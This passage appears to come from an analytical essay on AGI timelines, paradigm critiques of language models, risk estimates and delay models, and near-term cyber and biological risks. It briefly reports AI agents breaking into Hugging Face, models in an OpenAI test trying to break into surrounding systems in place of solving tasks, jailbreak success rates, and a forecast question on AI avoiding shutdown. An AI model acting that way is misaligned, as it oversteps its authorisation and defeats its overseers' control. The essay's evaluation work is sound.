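| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
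| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
| Models that reason step by step (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |

A critic who thinks AGI needs one more improvement on the scale of step-by-step reasoning should expect a very short wait, while one who thinks it needs a change as big as the multi-layer perceptron could reasonably expect not to live to see it. This is one reason to establish how big a change a critic thinks is needed before arguing about dates.

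The landmarks are also easier to recognise afterwards. Few people in 2017 knew how important the transformer would be, and the next paradigm may already exist in a paper that hardly anyone has read. In that case, the remaining delay would only be the time it takes people to notice and develop it.

The rule also assumes we know almost nothing about how often such advances happen, so its range is very wide. Suppose instead that the chance of an advance is one in nine every year. The chance of one within three years is then 1 − (8/9)³, or 30%, close to Alexander's 25%. But the chance of waiting more than 27 years is (8/9)²⁷, or about 4%, far below the rule's 25%. This change of assumption therefore affects his short-term estimate much less than his long-term one.

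### One advance or several

The short-term figure is much less secure if AGI needs more than one advance. If advances of a given size arrive at a steady but unknown rate, Lindy's law extends to n of them, and the chance of getting all n within x years is

(x/(t + x))ⁿ

If two advances as big as the transformer are needed rather than one, the time it takes to reach a one-in-four chance of having them rises from three years to nine, and the median wait rises from nine years to about 22. If three are needed, the figures are about 15 and 35 years. Alexander's argument therefore depends on only one new paradigm being needed.

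The number of unsolved problems doesn't determine how long the delay would be, because some may be small. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still lists continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved. Yet in October 2026 he said AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The previous December he had said it was five to ten years away. He has a company to promote, and he admitted that he used some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention. But his position is coherent if he thinks these problems need ordinary engineering rather than three more breakthroughs as large as the transformer.

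### From invention to AGI

Alexander's figures are for the invention of a new paradigm, and he expects AGI to follow soon after. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train a model the size of a human brain.

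Some of those resources would carry over. A data centre can run many kinds of program, and much of the software for managing large training runs isn't specific to transformers. But a new method might need different chips, or training data that nobody has collected. More importantly, ChatGPT wasn't AGI, and the critics themselves say that nine years of work on transformers still hasn't produced it. A successor might also need years of improvement after its first success.

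Each of Alexander's figures rises by the number of years it takes to develop a successor. Byrnes expects about two years from obscurity to superintelligence, which would give a one-in-four chance of AGI within five years and a median of 11 years. If a successor needed nine years, there would be a one-in-four chance within 12 years and a median of 18.

#### Would progress resume where language models stopped?

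Alexander also makes the bolder argument that the delay would last a few months. Companies have little reason to risk anything else while scaling up language models works. If it stopped working, he expects a period of confusion in which they would try proposals they already had until one worked. Progress would then continue at the same rate from the point where language models stopped. On this view, the trend in language models is the best guide to the date of AGI even if language models never reach it.

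This fits badly with his rule. If companies can find a new paradigm within months of needing one, the nine years since 2017 show only that they didn't need one, and can't be used to estimate how long a serious search would take. If the nine years do measure how hard such advances are to find, a few months seems far too optimistic.

Progress is most likely to resume where it stopped if the successor is built around a language model, because the successor would keep that model's abilities. A system that learns from video or from rewards would have to catch up first. It might do so very quickly. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes the old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. But nobody could predict such a sudden jump by extending the trend in language models.

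A stall could also frighten investors, leaving companies with less money just when they needed new ideas. And the proposals for other approaches may not be ready to use. François Chollet agrees with Alexander that companies neglect the alternatives, but he said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). His remark compares the present with a world in which researchers had made other choices. It gives no date for AGI, though it is sometimes used as evidence that AGI is far off.

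### Without language models, why expect AGI soon?

A good counterargument is that many people expect AGI soon only because language models have done so well. If the models turn out to be a dead end, there is little left to suggest that researchers will find something better in the next five to ten years. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its basic learning algorithm, and a machine that behaves intelligently for a while and then stalls doesn't show that researchers are one insight away from AGI.

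The usual argument for a short delay is that many groups can now afford to run experiments on roughly the scale of a human brain's lifetime of learning. If AGI mainly needed that much computing power and a lot of trial and error, it could come soon whether or not language models succeed. This is a reason to take the possibility of AGI within the next decade seriously, but not a very strong one, because nobody knows whether a human lifetime is the right amount. One person who made the argument in an online debate put the chance of AGI within ten years at only about 20% if current progress fizzled.

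For comparison, Alexander's rule gives a 53% chance of one transformer-sized advance within ten years and a 28% chance of two, without allowing any time for development. So 20% is reasonable for someone who suspects that AGI needs more than one such advance. Many people's estimates were much higher before they gave up on language models, but 20% is still well above what "not worth worrying about" suggests.

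### What the critics and forecasters expect

Critics who give dates mostly choose a decade or two. Byrnes guesses 10 to 20 years, and Marcus says at least ten. LeCun thinks that in five years researchers might at best know they are on a good path. All three assume a change of paradigm, so their estimates are forecasts about a successor to the current one, though nobody can check the reasoning behind them very closely.

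Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, belongs in a different group. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that current agents lack several abilities, including continual learning. But he expected researchers to work through these problems one by one, so his estimate of a decade to AGI doesn't clearly assume that language models will fail.

Surveys give a wide range of dates, partly because they define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of a panel in April and May 2026. Its definition requires a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of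 the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, is 2047.

People often quote 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and a 20% chance by 2039. The chance doesn't reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

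The forecasting site Metaculus has an earlier date. In August 2025, the median forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with a 25% chance by November 2027 and a 75% chance by December 2041. The median had moved only two months, to September 2032, when the reference site Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the page in March 2026. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, the AI has to pass a two-hour Turing test, among other things, in which judges use text, images and audio to try to expose it as an AI. It also needs some skill with robots, but it doesn't have to beat professionals in every office job.

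Neither survey assumes a change of paradigm. Their forecasters include people who expect language models to succeed and people who don't, so the combined date is too early for a world in which language models have failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance by 2036. She thinks it is equally likely that language models are enough or not, and that if they are, the chance by 2036 is 70%. Her chance if they aren't must then be

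(40% − 0.5 × 70%) ÷ 0.5 = 10%

If a critic convinces her that language models have failed, she should use 10%, since her original 40% would badly understate the delay.

Forecasters' recent record is also weak evidence about how long the delay would be. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and that experts had underestimated it too. By contrast, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post from November 2026, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than popular forecasts predict. Both are about the progress of today's systems, so someone who badly underestimated language models could still be right, or even too optimistic, about the method that replaces them.

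### Language models could help to invent their successor

A critic's date may also be too late if language models speed up the search for something better. The companies' own figures suggest that AI already does a lot of research work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several of them:

- Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
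- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these measures how much faster ideas arrive. People are poor judges of their own productivity, more code isn't necessarily better code, and the OpenAI figure measures how much the company uses AI, not how much it benefits. In a more relevant comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's models released in 2025.

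Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this could become self-sustaining, with better AI finding better algorithms, which produce still better AI, so that progress accelerates without extra researchers or chips. In their model, that happens if

return to research × research gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They put the last factor at about 6.5, so the middle factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

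To compare this with experience, they use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that gap, each point raised it by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They think fourfold is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would mean only about 4% per point. So the loop doesn't seem strong enough yet, though they think it is getting stronger and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

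Some forecasters now expect it very soon. *Quickly, There's No Time*, another post from November 2026, puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". That forecast depends on present systems continuing to improve, so a critic who expects them to stall has a reason to reject it.

But AI doesn't have to set off a self-sustaining acceleration to shorten the wait for a new paradigm. A modest, steady speed-up would be enough. Suppose that AI makes half of the necessary work four times faster and doesn't help with the other half. The search then takes

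0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625

of the time it would have taken, which would cut a nine-year wait to less than six. Even if AI did its half instantly, the wait would still be four and a half years.

The half that AI can't speed up may include the most important part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. Experiments could also slow progress, since they took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues mention that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might make such a breakthrough by chance, by finding an algorithm that learns from much less data and keeps learning while in use. Several critics say language models lack roughly these abilities.

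Even if Byrnes is right that language models will always be worse than people at inventing a new paradigm, the models could still write code and run experiments for the people inventing it. Critics who expect a delay of several decades therefore need to explain why these models won't be much use even as assistants.

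## Decide whether the delay lowers the risk

A delay can lower an estimate of risk in two ways. It can push the catastrophe past the last date the estimate covers, which lowers the estimate but only postpones the danger. This is the horizon effect. People can also use the extra years to make AGI less dangerous when it arrives, which lowers the conditional risk and makes people safer.

A forecaster can check roughly whether a delay lowers the risk or only postpones it. Suppose a critic persuades her that AGI will come ten years later than she thought. She can compare her old estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2036 with her new estimate of the risk by 2046. If they are the same, the critic has changed only her view of when AGI will arrive.

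### A disagreement that shrinks over a thousand years

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree look together for evidence that would change their minds. The participants were 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about it, mostly safety researchers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median concerned participant ended with a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic with 0.12%. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

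The two pairs of figures describe different outcomes, so they don't show that the two groups mainly disagree about dates. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse in which either the world's population stayed below one million or its annual output stayed below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The thousand-year figures also include AI halving the human population, or making people so miserable that they rate their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from a careers charity, concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years, but that chance includes these additional outcomes.

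Fortunately, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about this wider set of outcomes period by period.

| When one of the wider set of bad outcomes happens | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

These are medians of separate answers, so the columns needn't add up to 100%.

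For the same outcomes, the sceptics' estimate rises from 7.6% to 30% when they count a thousand years instead of 77, but the longer horizon accounts for only part of the apparent agreement between the groups. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate is about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. Widening the outcome while keeping the date at 2100 cuts that ratio to less than five, and extending the date to 3023 cuts it to about 1.3. Most of the fall in the ratio therefore comes from the wider definition. In percentage points, however, the wider definition increases the gap from 20 to 27, and the longer horizon then reduces it to 10. Anyone who quotes the 0.12% next to the 30% should mention that both the outcome and the date changed.

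Neither definition matches catastrophe in the sense of extinction or similar disempowerment, because neither covers a future in which people live comfortably but have lost all say over what happens to them. The wider definition also includes misery that people cause by misusing AI, which the sceptics gave a 4% chance by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading.

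### What the two groups disagreed about

The sceptics' median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. If an existential catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its estimate for such AI gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. A later date for powerful AI therefore can't explain the gap between the groups.

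The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought many important tasks would still need people, robotics would lag, and organisations would be slow to adopt new systems. They also doubted that AI would often develop goals that lead to extinction, thought killing everyone would remain difficult, and had more faith in society's response.

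Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different predictions about the next few years didn't explain much of it either. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

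Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other species after humans arrived. The study shows that someone can expect very capable AI this century and still put the risk of existential catastrophe far below 1%, for reasons that have little to do with language models. It can't show how common either view is, because it was small and the organisers chose people who disagreed.

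The participants also said how particular events would change their estimates, and two of the answers separate the horizon effect fairly clearly from a change in conditional risk. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030, the median sceptic would lower their estimate for 2100 from 0.10% to 0.05%. Many of the sceptics expected very powerful AI eventually, and a slowdown would make it less likely to arrive before then. One sceptic, whom the organisers call James, said his view would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century".

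A solution to the alignment problem that most careful experts accepted in principle would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2%, because they would then expect powerful AI to be much safer whenever it came. It wouldn't change the sceptics' estimate. A critic who wants to reassure people like the concerned participants has to explain what somebody will do with the extra time.

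### How people could use the time

A delay could lower the risk by giving alignment research more time, but only to the extent that the research carries over to whatever replaces language models. Suppose the conditional risk is 20%, and each year of research removes 5% of the remaining risk. Ten extra years would lower it to about 12%. If the successor is so different that the research is only half as effective, the same delay would lower it to about 15.5%. If none of the research carries over, the risk stays at 20% however long the delay lasts.

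Governments could also use the time to write laws, train inspectors and agree on what to do in an emergency. The 2023 study gives some evidence that people who worry about AI find this reassuring. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because growing public attention made a coordinated slowdown seem more likely. But a law helps only if it covers the successor. A law that applied only above a certain amount of training computation would miss a dangerous system that needed less. Public attention also grew in 2023 because GPT-4 had just come out, and a decade without such releases might not have the same effect.

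In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect time to help. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products and getting organisations to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, when factories gained little until their owners rearranged the whole building around the new motors. Slow adoption would let people find and fix most failures while they were still small. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, meaning able to absorb harm and recover, than try to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands.

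Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on language models failing, so it isn't a paradigm critique. It does assume that AI gains power mainly when people choose to rely on it. That assumption fits a hospital that waits for evidence before it lets a program prescribe drugs, but it fits less well with July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not chosen to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better security is the kind of resilience they have in mind, and that it would help against AI of any design.

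### What could get worse in the meantime

If companies keep building data centres while they wait for a better algorithm, whoever finds it can immediately run it on an enormous scale. Safety researchers call the unused capacity an overhang. If the world's computing power doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold during a ten-year delay. This growth makes the delay harmful only if the new algorithm runs well on that hardware and investors keep paying for data centres after language models have disappointed them, which they may not do.

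A delay could also increase the number of groups able to build AGI, as chips get cheaper and ideas spread. Suppose each developer independently has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. With n developers, the total risk is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 6% for three developers and 45% for thirty. Real developers would copy each other's precautions and mistakes, so their failures wouldn't be independent, and a well-behaved AI might help to contain a bad one. But it is hard to see thirty developers being as safe as three unless AGI remains expensive or somebody controls who may build it.

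If language models stall, attention to the risk could also fade. Many people would conclude that the warnings were wrong, and funders and politicians would turn to other issues. This matters a great deal if the next method gives little warning, but less if it improves slowly and visibly, because attention can return quickly, as it did after GPT-4.

These harms partly trade off against one another. A crash in AI investment would leave less spare hardware but probably also less money for safety research, while a continued boom would do the reverse. So a pessimist can't simply add up the worst version of each.

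### Byrnes's case for a later arrival with less warning

Steven Byrnes makes the strongest argument that a delay could leave people less prepared. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends an old scenario, "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small group's AI goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability very quickly (a leap known as "foom"). Most safety researchers now consider this scenario extremely unlikely. Byrnes thinks that's because they expect language models to lead all the way to superintelligence, an expectation he doesn't share.

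Byrnes believes the brain contains a fairly simple core method for figuring things out. He argues that brain-like AGI couldn't become useful early by copying people, as language models do. It would have to build up its understanding from scratch, so it would look like a toy for most of its development. By the time it did anything impressive that language models can't do, researchers would have solved nearly all of the problem. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Sixty people could do 30 person-years of work in six months. He contrasts this with the scenario forecast AI 2027, which by his account puts the corresponding work at millions of person-years.

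He also challenges anyone who expects a slower transition to name what would slow it down. It would have to be a missing ingredient that is hard to find, in a system that already looks impressive without it, and he can't think of one. Researchers who got stuck could consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works. And a system that could learn any job for itself wouldn't need years of adaptation to each industry, since people learn new professions without a redesigned brain.

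Outsiders can see how much computing power AI developers use, but Byrnes expects the finished method to need far less of it than language models do. A regulator watching the largest data centres might therefore see nothing unusual until very late. For most of the years of delay, nobody would have a system like the dangerous one to study.

#### Objections in the comments

Ryan Greenblatt, who also isn't sure that language models will reach superintelligence, wrote the most detailed reply. He expects weaker versions of the new method to come first, and to become useful sooner when combined with language models. He argues that a simple core doesn't imply quick development. Someone could explain the core of today's language models in a 30-page guide, but the models took many years of research to reach their current abilities.

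Greenblatt also answers the challenge to name something that would slow the transition. Early versions of the AI might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. So he expects somebody with a huge data centre to have an AI that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. On this account, spare hardware would speed up the transition but also let people see an early, clumsy version.

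Byrnes and Greenblatt disagreed about whether copying people would help the new method. Byrnes imagined a module in a woman's brain that made her repeat whatever she had heard others say in similar situations, and thought it would interfere with her learning. Greenblatt answered that language models do more than repeat their data. Training on random computer code makes them better at many other things, and a new method could use the same data.

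Both used game-playing programs as evidence. AlphaZero, which learned Go and other games by playing against itself, needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and then little more to surpass everyone. Greenblatt pointed out that Go programs as a whole took years to move through the human range. He estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best. But Greenblatt warned that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast.

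Another commenter argued that evolution must have found the brain's method through many small steps, each useful by itself, so researchers should also find useful parts along the way. A reply compared the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed steam engines gradually from cruder machines, but someone who took a modern one apart and copied it piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place.

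Greenblatt's objections, particularly that early versions would be inefficient, make the basement version look unlikely. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, though he lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases. But Greenblatt still expects the transition to take roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. That leaves little time to pass laws or start a new field of research, so Byrnes's worry doesn't depend on his most extreme numbers.

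### Formal models of how long to wait

Several writers have tried to calculate the best delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, he assumes medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching it immediately gives them more years on average than never launching it when

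(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% compares launching now with never launching, so it says nothing against waiting. Bostrom's more useful model allows the risk to fall while safety research continues. In a simple version, where p is the current risk of catastrophe, it is worth waiting a little longer as long as

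annual fall in p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the chance afterwards (1/1,400, or 0.07%). The left side is the benefit of waiting, and the right side is roughly the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. Starting from a risk of 50%, the best delays work out as follows:

| Share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes | Best delay |
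|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller calculations. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and it is shorter when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. Caring less about the distant future makes the best delay longer, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence usually makes it shorter.

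In the model, the value of a delay depends on the first column. If a stall in language models leaves researchers with no idea what to work on, the top row may apply, where waiting achieves almost nothing while about 170,000 people die every day. If researchers know what is coming and can study it, several years of delay could be very valuable.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out the timing that would minimise existential risk, a large gap for anyone whose main concern is human survival. In a note to the forum version, Bostrom says he had planned to work this out but left it for future work that might never get done. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) comes closer, weighing the risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that something else destroys humanity first. By Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the yearly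 percentage improvement in safety has fallen to the level of that background risk. If the background risk were 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and research removed 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the best wait would be about 38 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's model. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about whose deaths count, and better forecasts won't settle it.

Binder was still surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always help. For example, a reckless developer might go ahead if a technique cut the risk of launching from 60% to 40%.

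Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the support for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so Bostrom's arithmetic gives him more reason than most to want superintelligence soon, but he is worried about AI killing him before he reaches 65. Another reader noticed that Bostrom allows for medicine extending lives without superintelligence but never estimates how likely that is, even though it could push the best launch date back by as much as 50 years.

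Bostrom thinks that, under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, so that researchers can work on the real system. A delay caused by the failure of language models comes entirely before the new system exists. If Byrnes is right, there may be hardly any time for the more useful pause afterwards.

### Why a pause could help on one path and harm on another

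The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 would also have come early, since it applied to training the largest models. Byrnes's view of the pause depended on whether language models lead to transformative AI. If they do, a limit on training runs delays the dangerous system itself, and researchers can use the time to study models that already resemble it. If they don't, the limit may only push researchers to look for the missing algorithm.

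A small calculation shows how much the choice of path can matter. Let q be the chance that AGI will come from larger language models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would lower the conditional risk by four percentage points on that path and raise it by three on any other. The overall change, in percentage points, is

−4q + 3(1 − q)

The pause lowers the risk if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. Someone who is 90% sure that language models will stall should expect the pause to raise the risk by 2.3 points. So accepting a paradigm critique could turn them against this pause without making them less worried about AI.

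The three points of harm depend on Byrnes's guess about what idle researchers would do, and that guess could be wrong. A pause might also scare off investors, slow data centre construction and hold back the language models that would otherwise help people search for a successor. Each of these effects would make the pause less harmful on the other path.

A broader pause could address his objection more directly. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban that covers research into better algorithms as well as computing infrastructure. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce, though, because a few people with ordinary computers can work on an algorithm unnoticed.

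## Count the danger from systems that fall short of AGI

Language models may help to cause a catastrophe even if AGI is far off, or if critics are right that these models will never become AGI. A system can be far above human level in a few fields and far below it in most others. If those few include breaking into computers or designing weapons, its weaknesses elsewhere are little protection.

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, finds the arguments for AGI arriving soon fairly weak, but he still thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that the near-term risk is insignificant. He expects AI in the near future to keep roughly the uneven mix of abilities that language models have now, and he thinks such a system could become extremely powerful in some fields without approaching human level in others. In his view, arguing about when AGI will arrive distracts people from asking which abilities AI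 will have and what those would let it do.

Byrnes's comparison with chess engines illustrates this. Nobody fears Stockfish, but that is partly because the one thing it does superbly is harmless.

### Cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models on two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

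Both models can do the task, but ten attempts are too few to tell which is better. A model that succeeds six times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

The ranges are easier than most real targets, though, because the networks are small, nobody defends them, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how well these abilities would work against defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests. But it thinks recent models would probably do better with more computing power than it gave them.

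OpenAI has since tested a newer model on better-protected software. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, the company classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches this level if it can do either of the following:

- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help
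- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them so that opening a web file let Astra run commands on the computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a hardened operating system. This is strong evidence of skill at attacking software, but it doesn't show that Astra could defeat an organisation whose staff notice the intrusion and respond.

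OpenAI was also judging its own product, and some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating such abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 does about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it isn't much comfort, since it means that two companies had such a model.

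The "Critical" label describes what Astra can do, not how likely it is to cause a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats the likelihood of severe harm as a separate question that takes safeguards into account, and the company concluded that Astra's safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. One safeguard is training the model to refuse. When testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one got past the refusals would be

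1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

This overstates the danger, because attempts aren't independent and because OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors suspicious accounts. But refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker.

The model might also attack without any malicious user. OpenAI built a test, informed by the attack on Hugging Face, that gave models very hard tasks and let them try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one test by OpenAI, which developed Astra.

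Even a very damaging cyberattack would usually fall far short of causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. To do that much harm, it would have to cut off power, water or food in many countries for so long that societies could not recover, or set off something worse, such as a nuclear war. Engineers can disconnect machines, restore backups and run some equipment by hand. Most criminals want money, and governments have to fear retaliation.

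Defences are also improving. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software flaws, and software companies can use these models to search their own code before release. This may eventually favour defenders, but a hospital or water company can take a long time to install a fix. The models' measured ability is high, but it still looks unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

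### Biological and chemical weapons

Models answer biology questions very well, but making a weapon also takes practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps with that. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

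The main result was null. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

AI may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, the people with AI were more likely to reach the step than those without it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because the completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

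The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it didn't measure how much the models of late 2026 would help. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. But real weapon-makers would have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do, and those steps could easily stop a novice.

Anthropic uses two thresholds to assess this danger:

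- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- CB-2: the model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) treats Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, as having CB-1 capabilities, though the company admits it is difficult to be sure. The model scored 58% on a test of virology questions with images, while experts average 22%. These findings seem to conflict with the laboratory trial, but newer models, different tasks and Anthropic's deliberate caution could all explain the difference.

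Anthropic concluded that the model does not reach CB-2. It has few original ideas and poor strategic judgement, and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biologists who tested it gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, which indicates that it saves an expert meaningful time. One chemist gave it 0. An exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease was less reassuring. Biologists without a background in plant disease, working with people skilled in using AI, wrote plans that graders couldn't reliably distinguish from those of specialists. The exercise didn't require anyone to put the plans into practice.

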